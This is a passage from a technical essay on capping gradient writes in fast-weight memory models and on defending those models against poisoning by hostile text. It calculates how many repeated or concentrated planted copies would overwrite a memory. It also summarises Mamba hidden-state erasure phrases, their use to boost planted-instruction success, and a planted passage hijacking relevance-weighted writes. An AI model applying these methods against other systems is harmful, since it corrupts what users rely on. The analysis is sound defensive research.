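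*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025), which reimplemented Titans because no official code was available, reports the opposite result. Longer chunks gave better scores on a task of filling in hidden words in news articles. But in this version, attention covers only a few fixed tokens, the current chunk, and an equally long block of content from the memory. A longer chunk therefore widens the attention as well as combining more tokens into each write, and the wider attention could account for the whole gain.

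Other experiments by Di Nepi and colleagues show how little a memory can matter to the output. With 32-token chunks, accuracy was 5.51% for the full model and 5.23% without the memory, compared with 5.58% for a similar Transformer that read the whole text at once. When they trained the memory's weights for 50 passes through the data with the rest of the model frozen, the scores changed only in the fourth decimal place. The memory made more difference in a film-recommendation test, where it raised the average ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44.

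### Restoring each token's own weight

A chunk-wise update also discards the order of its tokens. LaCT with momentum, for example, averages the tokens' momentum factors into one number for the whole chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency* proposes a method, E²-TTT, that keeps each token's own step size β, momentum factor μ and retention factor a. If G is a token's negative gradient at the start of the chunk and M is the accumulated momentum, each token in turn updates

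M to μM + βG, and then W to aW + M

For a chunk of two tokens, writing this out shows that the second token's gradient enters the final memory with weight β₂, and the first token's with weight

β₁(a₂ + μ₂)

With more tokens the bracket gets longer, but it still contains only single numbers. The model can therefore compute every token's weight at once and add up the weighted gradients. This gives exactly the memory that token-by-token updates would produce by the end of the chunk.

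This loosens the limit on a single token. The step size is at most 0.01, and so is the last token's weight. But if the later tokens' momentum and retention factors are all close to 1, the first of 512 tokens can get a weight close to 512 × 0.01, or 5.12. In a more ordinary case, the momentum gate is halfway open, which in this design means μ ≈ 0.979, and an early token's weight can reach about 0.47 with retention near 1. The factors in the bracket belong to the later tokens, so whoever writes the rest of the chunk can influence how strongly an early statement counts. Momentum also carries over into the next chunk, so a token's weight can eventually exceed 5.12.

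The method doesn't remove the overshoot or the delay, because it still computes gradients and outputs from the memory at the start of the chunk. In a linear memory with squared error and no momentum or fading, 512 copies of a unit key in one chunk at a rate of 0.01 would multiply the error by −4.12. Updating after each token would leave 0.6% of the error.

Separate weights for each token seem to help the model store isolated facts. The table shows the percentage of passkeys retrieved by models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on texts of about 2K tokens. All but the attention-only model share one architecture and differ in how they combine a chunk's gradients.

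| Update | 2K tokens | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| E²-TTT | 95.6 | 95.4 | 93.6 |
| E²-TTT with momentum and retention averaged over the chunk | 25.2 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| LaCT's update | 99.8 | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Attention only | 26.8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

The paper attributes the difference to the per-token factors. That can't be the whole explanation, since LaCT's update also averages momentum, and LaCT did best at 2K. The advantage also shrinks on a second retrieval task, where E²-TTT scored 40.6% at 8K and 6.0% at 16K.

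The researchers also shuffled the trained model's step sizes among the tokens of each text, so the same step sizes occurred but at the wrong places. Perplexity rose only from 19.94 to 20.39, but passkey retrieval at 16K fell from 93.6% to 6.0%. This is much more direct evidence that the learned gates pick out the tokens worth writing than an improvement in average perplexity. It is less reassuring about hostile text, because the passkey is itself an odd sentence surrounded by unrelated material, and the gates might respond similarly to a planted instruction.

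The ceiling on the step size could probably be lower. In the 340-million-parameter model, lowering it tenfold, which also cuts the largest possible weight from 5.12 to about 0.5, worsened WikiText perplexity from 25.5 to 26.1. LAMBADA perplexity improved from 25.0 to 23.0, and average accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed at 49.1%. Raising the ceiling tenfold worsened WikiText perplexity to 28.8. The comparison didn't include passkey retrieval, the test most likely to reveal a loss of isolated facts.

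## Can an attacker get past the limits by sending many inputs?

The limits described so far apply to one token or chunk at a time. Someone who controls a long passage, such as a web page the model reads, can make thousands of writes that each stay within the limit, and these writes can add up.

Suppose a cap keeps every write to a size of at most m. Without forgetting, N writes can move the memory by at most Nm. With a retention factor a, each new write comes after the earlier ones have faded by that factor, so the total is at most

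m + am + a²m + … + aᴺ⁻¹m = m(1 − aᴺ)/(1 − a)

However large N becomes, the inputs can move the memory no more than m/(1 − a) from where fading alone would have taken it. The table gives the largest possible movement for m = 0.1.

| Number of writes | No forgetting | a = 0.999 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 10 |
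| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

With a = 0.99, the ceiling is 10, or 100 times the cap on a single write. Momentum raises the ceiling further, because a momentum factor of 0.9 lets one gradient contribute up to ten times its own size over successive steps.

The writes add up to these totals only if they all point in the same direction. If the memory forgets nothing, 100 writes of size 0.1 in one direction move it by 10, but 100 writes of that size at right angles to each other move it by only 1. An attacker with a fixed amount of text can therefore plant one association strongly or many weakly.

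The problem in the first column can occur without an attacker. *FG²-GDN* (2026) points out that under the purely additive rule, W + vkᵀ, the memory can grow without limit over a long text, and its associations increasingly interfere with each other.

An attacker may also scatter hostile writes through ordinary text, which changes the memory between them. This doesn't weaken the bound in a linear memory with clipped errors. Each ordinary write is still a gradient step on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and such a step can't push two copies of the memory further apart if the effective step is between 0 and 2. So if both copies receive the same later keys and values and there is no forgetting, N scattered hostile writes leave them at most Nm apart. A memory with several layers has no such guarantee, because its loss isn't convex.

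### What repetition costs

A small step size makes each write weaker, but an attacker can repeat the write. For a key of length 1, every delta-rule write multiplies the error by 1 − β, so n copies of the same key and value leave

(1 − β)ⁿ

of the original error. The table shows how many copies it takes to store a given share of the new value.

| Step size | Half | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
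| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 459 |

For small β, storing 90% takes about 2.3/β copies, so making the step size ten times smaller makes the attacker write about ten times as much. This is often still feasible. At β = 0.01, the attacker needs about 230 copies. If each copy is a sentence of 20 tokens, they take 4,600 tokens, less than 2% of a 256,000-token text. An attacker who can fill whole chunks or steer the gate towards its ceiling can write even less.

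Clipping increases the number of inputs an attacker needs, especially for large values. With a unit key, an empty memory and β = 0.5, four copies of an input store more than 90% of a value of length 10 if errors aren't clipped. If errors are clipped at 1, each copy moves the memory's answer by at most 0.5, so reaching 90% takes 18 copies. For a value of length 1,000, it takes 1,800 copies.

Forgetting can cap the effect of sending more copies. With β = 0.1, errors clipped at 1 and a = 0.99, no number of copies can push the answer past a length of 10, so the memory never gets close to returning the value of length 1,000. But if ordinary values have length 1, an answer of length 10 may be enough for the attacker.

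Forgetting also penalises an attacker who spreads the copies out. Suppose the memory fades at every token with a = 0.99, and nothing else writes near the key. Right after each copy, the share of the value in the memory settles at

β/(1 − (1 − β)aˢ)

where s is the number of tokens from one copy to the next. With β = 0.1, that share is 92% if the copies follow each other directly, 38% if there is one every 20 tokens, and 15% if there is one every 100. With β = 0.5, the last figure is 61%. A small step combined with forgetting therefore forces the attacker to concentrate the copies in one place, where a reader or a filter is more likely to notice them.

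### When ordinary text writes to the same address

The attacker's copies may have to compete with true statements about the same thing. Suppose a text writes repeatedly to one unit key. A share p of the writes, scattered at random, carry the false value 1,000, and the rest, which are the majority, carry the true value, 0. With a small step size and no forgetting, the memory's answer settles near the point where the effects of the true and false writes balance.

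Without clipping, that point is the average, 1,000p. If 10% of the writes are false, the memory returns about 100. With errors clipped at c, each false write can pull with a strength of only c, and the true writes pull back in proportion to the answer's distance x from 0. The balance is then

pc = (1 − p)x, so x = cp/(1 − p)

With c = 1, the answer moves by only 0.11 when 10% of the writes are false, and by 0.67 when 40% are. Above 50%, the true writes can no longer offset the false ones, and the answer climbs towards 1,000. A clipped memory thus behaves somewhat like a median, which a minority of extreme values can't move far.

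This is probably the strongest protection that clipping gives against many inputs, but it depends on the order of the writes and the address they go to. If the false writes come together at the end of the text, each one moves the answer by a further βc and no later write moves it back. The protection also depends on the share of writes at that address that are false, not their share of the whole text. Many facts appear in a document only once or not at all, so there may be no true writes to counter an attacker's false ones.

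### What bounded contributions guarantee in other fields

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have studied the same problem, with training examples or computers in place of tokens. Private training is meant to prevent anyone from inferring a person's data from the finished model. A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one item in the data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A weaker version also allows a small extra probability δ.

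Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, achieve this weaker version by computing a separate gradient for each example in a random group, clipping each gradient to a length of at most C, averaging them, and adding random noise in proportion to C. In one of their settings, each group contains about 1% of the data, the noise is four times C before averaging, and training takes 10,000 steps. Their analysis gives ε ≈ 1.26 with δ = 0.00001 for this setting.

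The guarantee needs both the clipping and the noise. Clipping keeps any one example's gradient from being too large for the noise to hide. Without noise, and with all other random choices held fixed, training is deterministic, so a small change to the data can change the probability of a particular model from 1 to 0. No finite ε can bound that change. The inner loops described earlier clip without adding noise, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

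If the noise were added, reading back something that a single token stored would return mostly noise. At the level in that setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 4C in any given direction, while one token can contribute at most C. Differential privacy requires an outcome to depend very little on any one item, so it conflicts with a memory for isolated facts, which has to depend on single items.

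Even the full guarantee gets weaker as the number of hostile items grows. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use a non-negative score for how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. They prove that changing k items can't reduce this score below e^(−kε) times its original value. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can lower the score by at most about 10% with one item and 63% with ten, and needs at least 24 items to lower it by 90%.

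For small ε, that minimum is roughly 2.3/ε, the same form as the 2.3/β copies needed to store 90% of an association. However, Ma and colleagues' bound applies to every possible attack, while the delta-rule count is for one simple attack, and a cleverer one might need fewer writes. In their experiments, attacks on two kinds of private learner worked once the attacker could change enough items, but did less damage than the bound allows.

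Distributed training is closer to a sequence of capped writes. In each round, many computers, called workers, send updates to a central server, and some may be faulty or hostile. The server can protect itself by discarding updates far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small but consistent changes got past all the defences known at the time. Corrupting 20% of the workers reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%.

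Those defences judged each round separately. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that any training procedure that ignores past rounds fails to converge under attacks coordinated over time. It proposes averaging each worker's updates over many rounds, which shrinks random variation and exposes a steady push in one direction. It combines this with centred clipping, which limits how far each update can be from a common reference point. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presents an attack that gets around centred clipping, along with a new defence.

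A cap on writes to fast weights applies to each write separately, so a thousand small writes in the same direction can all pass. In distributed training, the server can add up each worker's updates because it knows which worker sent them. This is harder to do with text, which isn't normally labelled by author. An operator who knew which tokens came from the user and which came from a retrieved web page could add up the writes from each source, but would have no such labels within a single page.

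Research on online learning, where a learner responds to data points one at a time, limits the harm from bad points according to how many there are. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) measures regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, only on rounds that aren't outliers. With a simple filter on extreme gradients, this regret grows by an amount proportional to k, the number of outliers, and no method can do better when an adversary chooses the outliers.

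The extra loss per round shrinks towards zero if the number of hostile rounds, k, stays at 100 while the sequence grows, but it may not shrink if 1% of all rounds are hostile. The theory fits a linear memory fairly well because the loss is convex. However, it compares the learner with one fixed memory for the whole text, which is a modest standard when the text keeps changing subject. Van Erven and colleagues also found a milder case, in which the outliers are the most extreme values of a fixed distribution. The learner can then tolerate them even if their number grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Typing errors and broken formatting may resemble that case, but text planted by an attacker doesn't.

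### Short phrases that erase a Mamba model's memory

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Mamba, a recurrent model that compresses the text into a fixed-size state. Mamba doesn't use gradients to write to this state, so clipping doesn't apply, but its gates resemble the ones described earlier. Each token determines how much of the old state Mamba keeps and how much new content it adds.

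*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that a short phrase can erase most of the state even when the gates are bounded. If each token in the phrase keeps at most a share ρ of the old state, L tokens keep at most ρᴸ. With ρ = 0.5, ten tokens leave less than 0.1%. The damage accumulates through the retention factor, the share of the old state that each token keeps, so a cap on the size of new content wouldn't stop it.

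Their benchmark, RoBench-25, tests whether models still remember a text after reading such a phrase. It contains 120 abstracts of machine-learning papers, each with two true-or-false questions. In the main test, the model reads one target abstract, then one of seven attack phrases or none, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions about the target. The score is 0 for guessing or worse and 1 for a perfect result. The table shows scores from runs without defensive instructions.

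| Model | Design | No phrase | Average over seven phrases | Worst phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Mostly Mamba, some attention | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba lost 62% of its score on average, and the worst phrase reduced it almost to guessing. But its starting score was only 0.242, which means it got 62% of answers correct, where guessing gives 50%. Across all the test settings, five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy significantly, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

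Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its score was already so close to zero that the phrases could barely lower it. SmolLM3 is a more useful comparison, and the phrases barely affected it. Unlike Mamba, however, it was trained to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of that size with such training. Their argument that the recurrent design causes the weakness therefore relies mainly on the analysis of the state.

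Mamba might also have been obeying a request to forget rather than losing information. In a larger set of phrases, a harmlessly worded phrase lowered its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and a phrase of the same form that mentioned deletion lowered it by 7.5, so obedience can't explain most of the 7.5-point loss. The phrases probably didn't erase everything, though, because a reminder of the target abstract just before the questions raised the model's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165.

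The seven phrases did not harm Jamba, possibly because its attention layers can look back at the original text. One other phrase reduced Jamba's score to zero, but it did the same to Pythia, so Le Mercier and colleagues don't treat that result as evidence about recurrent memory. The newer Mamba-2 mostly resisted the seven phrases, but other phrases reduced its score to zero.

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested whether phrases of this kind make it easier to plant instructions in a text. For Jamba, adding them raised the success rate of planted instructions from 0.490 to 0.743. The rate rose from 0.403 to 0.510 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which is a Transformer, and fell from 0.272 to 0.165 for a 70-billion-parameter one. We would expect the larger increase for Jamba if its memory had lost the original instructions. But the added text also tells the model to ignore what came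 before, and the three models differ in training and size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on memory.

An operator could watch for a sudden loss of state. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) proposes a detector that tracks how much of the state each token lets through. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.961 against attackers who ignore the detector and 0.842 against the strongest attackers who adapt to it. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score, with 1 as the best value. The tests covered models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters and a transfer to Zamba2, a hybrid model that also uses attention.

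### What happens without a reset

An image experiment shows how badly a gradient-trained memory can perform when hostile inputs keep arriving. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against images with tiny changes designed to cause misclassification. For each image, it adjusts a small set of added vectors by gradient descent, classifies the image, and then resets the vectors to their starting values.

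On altered ImageNet photographs, the method classified 61.70% correctly when reset after every image and 62.76% when reset after every 32. Without resets, accuracy fell to 0.14%. The accuracy of an earlier version, which used a single set of vectors, fell from 49.92% to 0.48%.

The method uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. The step size in these experiments is 0.0005, so a single update normally moves each entry of the vectors by about that much or less, even when the gradient is huge. The vectors therefore became useless through many small updates, which a cap on single updates doesn't prevent.

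It is less clear that the hostile images caused the collapse. Their designer meant each one to fool the classifier, not to corrupt the vectors for later images. Wang and colleagues mention both poisoning and an ordinary build-up of errors as possible explanations, but the comparison doesn't include a run on unaltered images, which could help distinguish the two. It also doesn't test any setting between a reset every 32 images and no reset, so we can't tell how quickly the collapse happens.

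### The missing experiment

A search of recent preprints found no experiment comparing poisoning of the same gradient-written memory with and without clipping. Lei and colleagues tested with corrupted digits, but their test involved no attacker.

There is more work on AI agents that store records of past interactions and look them up later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack that succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the records poisoned. An agent retrieves only the records that match its current task, so a few poisoned records can make up much of what it reads, just as a few writes can dominate one address in a linear memory. But these attacks add records instead of changing weights, so they don't test any of the limits on a write.

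*DeltaNet-PC* (2026) makes the nearest comparison with and without a clip, using a model with a delta-rule memory. The standard version limits each component of a gradient to a size of 2, but this gradient adjusts the network's activations, not the memory directly. Removing the clip left accuracy at 100% on three recall tasks. On a fourth, which links handwritten characters to digits, the model made one error in 16,384 tests without the clip and two with it. All four tasks used clean data, and each version was trained only once per task.

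## What is lost when a surprising input cannot write strongly?

A limit on writes also weakens what true sentences write into memory. Suppose one line of a long contract moves the delivery date to March, and one line of a web page falsely calls a medicine safe for children. If both produce gradients of the same length, any limit based only on length shrinks them equally. Telling the two lines apart requires other information, such as who wrote each line, whether another passage agrees with it, or what the user will ask about.

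### What a single exposure stores

Suppose a linear memory has unit keys and a step size of 1, and a new value is at a distance of 10 from the memory's current output. Without a limit, one write stores the value. If the model clips the length of the error at 1, each write moves the output by 1, so the value has to appear ten times to be stored.

A smaller step size slows learning in a different way. Each cell in the table gives the share of the change that one write stores, followed by the number of writes needed to store 90% of it.

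| Rule | Distance 1 | Distance 10 | Distance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, no clipping | 100%; 1 | 100%; 1 | 100%; 1 |
| β = 1, error clipped at 1 | 100%; 1 | 10%; 9 | 1%; 90 |
| β = 0.1, no clipping | 10%; 22 | 10%; 22 | 10%; 22 |
| β = 0.1, error clipped at 1 | 10%; 22 | 1%; 90 | 0.1%; 900 |

The small step slows all learning, so even a minor update takes 22 writes. Clipping does not affect minor updates, but it slows large corrections in proportion to their size. For corrections over a distance of more than about 24, clipping at full step size takes more writes than using the small step without clipping.

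Whether a partial write is enough depends on what the address held before. After one clipped write to an empty memory, a value of length 10 comes back with length 1 but the right direction, so later layers that respond mainly to direction could still recognise it. Clipping does the most harm when a text revises an earlier statement. Suppose the memory returns an old value of length 5, and the new value has the same length but is at right angles to it, so the two are about 7.07 apart. After one clipped write, the memory returns a vector with a component of 4.29 along the old value and only 0.71 along the new one. The component along the new value becomes the larger one only after the fourth write.

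### An outlier or a real change?

In statistics, this is the problem of telling an outlier from a real change after a single observation. Suppose the correct value for a key has always been 0, and a 10 appears. Either the correct value has changed, and later observations will also be 10, or the 10 is a one-off error, and later observations will be 0 again. A second observation would usually show which, unless an attacker supplies it, but many documents mention a fact only once.

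Let π be the probability that the change is real, and let w be the fraction of the distance that the write covers. The memory then returns 10w, and the expected squared error at the next read is

100[π(1 − w)² + (1 − π)w²]

This is smallest when w = π, so the best write covers a fraction of the distance equal to the probability that the surprise is true. The distance affects only the factor of 100, so it doesn't change the best fraction unless large surprises are more or less likely to be true than small ones.

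With β = 1, clipping at 1 sets w to 1 divided by the distance, or 0.1 here. If 90% of such surprises are true, the expected squared error is 10 for the full write and 73 for the clipped write. If only 10% are true, it is 90 for the full write and 9 for the clipped write. Clipping therefore suits sources whose large surprises are mostly false. It may suit a web page that anyone can edit, but it is a poor choice for a contract, where most new names and numbers are both surprising and correct.

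Behrouz and colleagues designed Titans to give priority to surprising events, but they based Yaad on a supposed human coping mechanism in which memory doesn't store the values of extreme events.

### Recall in Titans and MIRAS

Tests that hide an item in a long text come closest to measuring one-shot learning, because the model reads the item only once. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on three versions of RULER's single-item task, labelled PK, N and W. PK hides the item in synthetic noise. The table gives the percentage of items recalled from 16,000-token texts.

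| Model | PK | N | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans memory, no attention | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Sun and colleagues' layers | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DeltaNet and the layers from Sun and colleagues also write more strongly when the error is larger, yet they lost nearly every item in two of the three tests, so responding to surprise isn't enough. Behrouz and colleagues credit Titans' lead to its momentum, forgetting gate and multi-layer memory. Their ablation supports all three, since accuracy on long texts fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum, to 85.6% without forgetting, and to 85.3% with a linear memory.

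Of these three parts, only momentum strengthens the effect of a surprising token. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising steps, and the memory would not store the details that follow a surprising event. Clipping the gradient before it enters the momentum would also weaken the storage of those details. But momentum also changes how ordinary tokens are written, and none of the ablations varies only the strength of surprising writes.

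The MIRAS models Moneta, Yaad and Memora provide a closer comparison. They have the same two-layer memory but differ in their inner loss and in how they retain old content. Yaad limits the effect of large errors, Memora uses the squared error, and Moneta uses the cube of the error. Behrouz and colleagues list nine scores for each model on texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. These average 92.5% for both Yaad and Memora and 93.3% for Moneta, though the averages printed in the paper differ slightly. In the hardest setting, Yaad scored 67.4%, Memora 70.4% and Moneta 70.8%.

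Limiting large errors therefore seems to have reduced Yaad's recall little, if at all, much as removing the clip hardly changed MemDLM's best score. But Yaad may have learned during training to raise its token-dependent threshold for the kind of item hidden in these tests, so a fixed threshold might reduce recall more.

Moneta's exponent p controls how strongly a surprising input is written, because the write to a linear memory scales with the error raised to the power p − 1. At p = 1, every error produces the same size of write, and at p = 4, doubling the error makes the write eight times as large. Behrouz and colleagues tried seven values from 1 to 4 and found no steady trend. Performance was best at 3 and worst at 4, so giving surprising tokens more weight doesn't reliably help, even without an attacker.

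### Losing a fact after the write

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) starts from the claim that later updates overwrite rare tokens from early in a text. If so, those tokens are lost because they are poorly protected after the write, not because the write was weak, and letting surprising inputs write more strongly would only delay the loss.

A rough calculation for the delta rule shows how short the delay can be. Suppose the memory has no separate forgetting gate and later keys are unit vectors in random directions in 128 dimensions. On average, each later write with step size β removes a share β/128 of what the first token left at its own address. If every token has a step size of 1, the first write stores the whole value, but only about 0.04% of it is left after 1,000 more tokens. With a step size of 0.1 throughout, the first write stores only 10% of the value, but 4.6%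 of the full value is left after the same number of tokens.

The small step size does better than the large one after about 330 tokens. A small step size therefore hurts one-shot learning over short distances but can help it over long ones. It would be best to write the rare fact strongly and everything after it weakly, but no single fixed step size can do both.

The evidence that later updates overwrite rare tokens is weaker than it looks. Swamynathan tested whether a small model of 15.8 million parameters could repeat a string of eight digits hidden in children's stories. With fast weights alone, the model never reproduced the whole string, and Swamynathan takes this as confirmation of overwriting. But a score of zero could also mean that the memory never stored the digits, or stored them in a form the model couldn't read. In the same experiments, the model also scored zero when it had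 an exact copy of the digits.

### Does a write memorise anything?

All of this depends on a write storing a value that a read can recover. The study of key-value binding by Liu and colleagues casts doubt on that. In it, models trained with gradient ascent did about as well as models trained with descent. When trained models took extra inner-loop steps at test time, the inner loss fell, so the memory fitted its keys and values better, but performance got steadily worse in both language modelling and rendering scenes from new angles.

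Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, since the slow weights had adapted to the original number of steps. The experiment therefore shows that a closer fit doesn't always help, but it leaves open whether a model trained with a closer fit from the start would do worse.

The main theorem concerns memories whose last layer is linear and has no bias. One gradient step adds the outer product gφ(k)ᵀ to that layer's weights. Here φ(k) is the activation that the key k produces just before the last layer, and g is the step size times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's output. This update has the same form as linear attention's additive rule, W + vkᵀ, with φ(k) as the key and g as the value.

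The loss determines g, which is βv for an inner-product loss and β times the error for a squared-error loss. Both updates fit the theorem, but only the squared-error update corrects what the memory already holds.

Liu and colleagues then simplified LaCT step by step until only linear attention was left. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The perplexities are for texts of 32,000 tokens.

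| Change to LaCT | Perplexity | Difference from row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.43 | |
| Update only the memory's last layer | 15.93 | −0.50 |
| Remove weight normalisation | 16.31 | +0.38 |
| Replace the multi-layer memory with a linear one | 16.23 | −0.08 |
| Remove per-token step sizes | 16.12 | −0.11 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | −0.15 |
| Remove Muon | 16.80 | +0.83 |

The final model is only 0.37 worse than the original, which supports the view that LaCT doesn't need an elaborate memorising procedure. Perplexity rose only when weight normalisation, which limits the size of the memory, or Muon, which limits the size of the update, was removed. Removing per-token step sizes and momentum, which allow some tokens to have a stronger effect than others, caused no loss.

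With an inner-product loss, we would expect this of the step sizes, since the slow weights can adjust the length of each value instead. (A fixed rate also did as well as a token-dependent one in the ViT³ ablation.) But in the delta rule, β also determines how much of the old answer a write removes, which changing the value's length can't do.

Average perplexity is also a poor measure of how well a model recalls facts that appear once, because they make up so little of the text. For example, shuffling E²-TTT's step sizes hardly changed its perplexity but ruined its passkey recall on long texts. The table therefore doesn't show that a model can recall rare facts without strong writes.

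Liu and colleagues tested only LaCT and Han and colleagues' image model, neither of which uses the error in its writes. They expect their theory to extend to Titans and ATLAS, but they exclude models such as TTT-E2E, whose inner loss is the whole network's prediction loss. The theorem as stated also leaves out Moneta and Yaad, because their memories normalise the output of the last layer. For all these models, recall tests are a better measure than the inner loss of how much a limit on writes would harm the memory.

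### Storing surprising tokens exactly

A model can keep rare inputs without large writes by storing them outside the fast weights. SR-TTT, the design that Swamynathan examines, adds a cache of limited size to each layer. The cache stores exact copies of tokens whose inner loss is above roughly the 95th percentile of recent losses. The model looks them up by attention and adds the result to the output of the fast weights.

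The first version of the paper reported that the cache raised recall by up to 23 percentage points, a result Swamynathan has since retracted. The test had scored the model at positions where the answer was already part of its input, so the model only had to copy it. Under the same scoring, a model trained on texts that never gave the answer beforehand reached 100% within 100 training steps. The cache also had access to later tokens. After corrections, no model reproduced the digit string in any of 2,250 trials, with or without the cache.

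One reason is that the filter missed early items. When the digits came a tenth of the way into the text, at most 1% of them were still in the cache when the question arrived. When they came halfway through a text of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, 49% to 66% were. Early in a text the memory has learned nothing, so every token has a large inner loss and the digits don't stand out. Swamynathan suggests that Titans and similar models may have the same bias, because with squared error a larger loss also means a larger gradient.

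Forcing the digits into the cache didn't fix recall. Two versions of the model still scored 0 out of 450 each. At the text length used in training, the better version got 17.4% of individual digits right, where guessing gives 10%. The cache looks up tokens by content and ignores their positions, which makes it hard to distinguish eight similar digits or recover their order. The model also multiplies the cache's output by a learned factor of about 0.08, which leaves little of the signal.

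These failures come from one small model trained with one seed, so they don't rule out exact storage. A larger model with a better lookup might succeed, but its cache would give a hostile author new ways to attack. A planted falsehood that is surprising enough would enter the cache at full strength, and neither clipping nor later writes to the fast weights would weaken it. The author could also fill the cache with nonsense, which may push out true facts. The filter compares each token's loss with recent losses, so a passage in which well over 5% of the tokens are extremely surprising would raise the threshold and keep a moderately surprising fact after it out of the cache. The factor of 0.08 offers some protection against these attacks, but it limits useful recall just as much.

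### Choosing which chunks to write strongly

Another way is to vary the strength of each write according to what the user wants to know. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Feng and colleagues' models, which normally write every chunk with the same step size. The paper first tests whether write strength matters, using LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, with annotations showing which chunks contain the answer.

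Strengthening the writes for only the answer chunks raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 33.6% to 37.8%. Doing this for the irrelevant chunks instead lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. This is the most direct evidence here that strong writes can help, and the model has an inner-product loss, like the ones Liu and colleagues tested. But the benefit depended on the chunk's content, not on how surprising it was.

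Select-TTT has to estimate which chunks matter. It passes each token's hidden state through the model's output layer, which turns it into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. It then calculates how improbable the words of the user's question are at that position, as an average negative log-probability. The chunk's score s is the mean over the 10% of positions where the question is most probable, so a low score means high relevance. With T chunks, the step size of chunk i is multiplied by

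λᵢ = min(10, T · exp(−sᵢ/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/0.1))

The multipliers average 1 before the cap of 10 applies, so giving a relevant chunk more strength leaves less for the others. The table shows percent accuracy when the models use the method only at test time. LoCoMo is a second set of questions about long conversations.

| Model and benchmark | No fast-weight writes | Equal writes | Select-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
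| Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval-S | 33.4 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongMemEval-S | 27.2 | 25.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoCoMo | 39.55 | 38.90 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, LoCoMo | 25.15 | 25.45 | 26.19 |

The gains are consistent but modest. The largest, from 33.6% to 37.4%, is 19 more correct answers out of 500. Wu and colleagues find larger improvements on questions that combine several pieces of evidence than on questions about a single session. Llama's accuracy on facts that a user had mentioned in one session fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a difference of only three questions.

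The estimates of relevance are also often wrong. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained part of the answer only 20% of the time, and at least one of the top five did 58% of the time. Select-TTT still came within half a point of the best result obtained with known answer chunks, so some of its gain may come from something other than finding the right chunk.

Removing the cap lowered Llama's accuracy from 37.4% to 34.6%, even though no one was attacking the model. A history of 115,000 tokens has about 56 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so without the cap one chunk's multiplier could reach about 56. Limiting one chunk's influence can therefore help the model use true information as well as restrict false information.

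The method requires the question in advance. A fact that matters only for a later question gets a weak write, and without a question the method goes back to equal writes. Planted text unrelated to the question gets a multiplier below 1, so it does less damage than under equal writes. However, an attacker who can guess the question can write a passage designed to make the question's words probable.

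That passage wouldn't need to be much more relevant than the rest. Suppose 55 of 56 chunks have the same score and the planted chunk's score is lower by 0.5, meaning the question's words are about 1.65 times as probable at its best positions. The formula gives the planted chunk a multiplier of 41, which the cap reduces to 10, and every other chunk a multiplier of 0.28. With a difference of 1, the others drop to about 0.003. The cap limits the planted chunk's own write but doesn't raise the other chunks' multipliers back up, so a single well-aimed passage could keep nearly all the true evidence out of the fast weights. Wu and colleagues' main experiments don't include planted text, so we don't know how easily someone planting text could achieve such a difference in practice.

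## How can a limit be chosen and tested?

No formula gives the best cap, because the answer depends on how much recall a developer will give up for a given reduction in influence. The developer has to measure that trade-off, which takes six steps:

1. Record the length of each token's inner-loop gradient on ordinary text.
2. Pick candidate caps at set percentiles of those lengths.
3. Train one model with each cap in place, and one without a cap.
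4. Measure how often each model recalls facts that a text stated only once.
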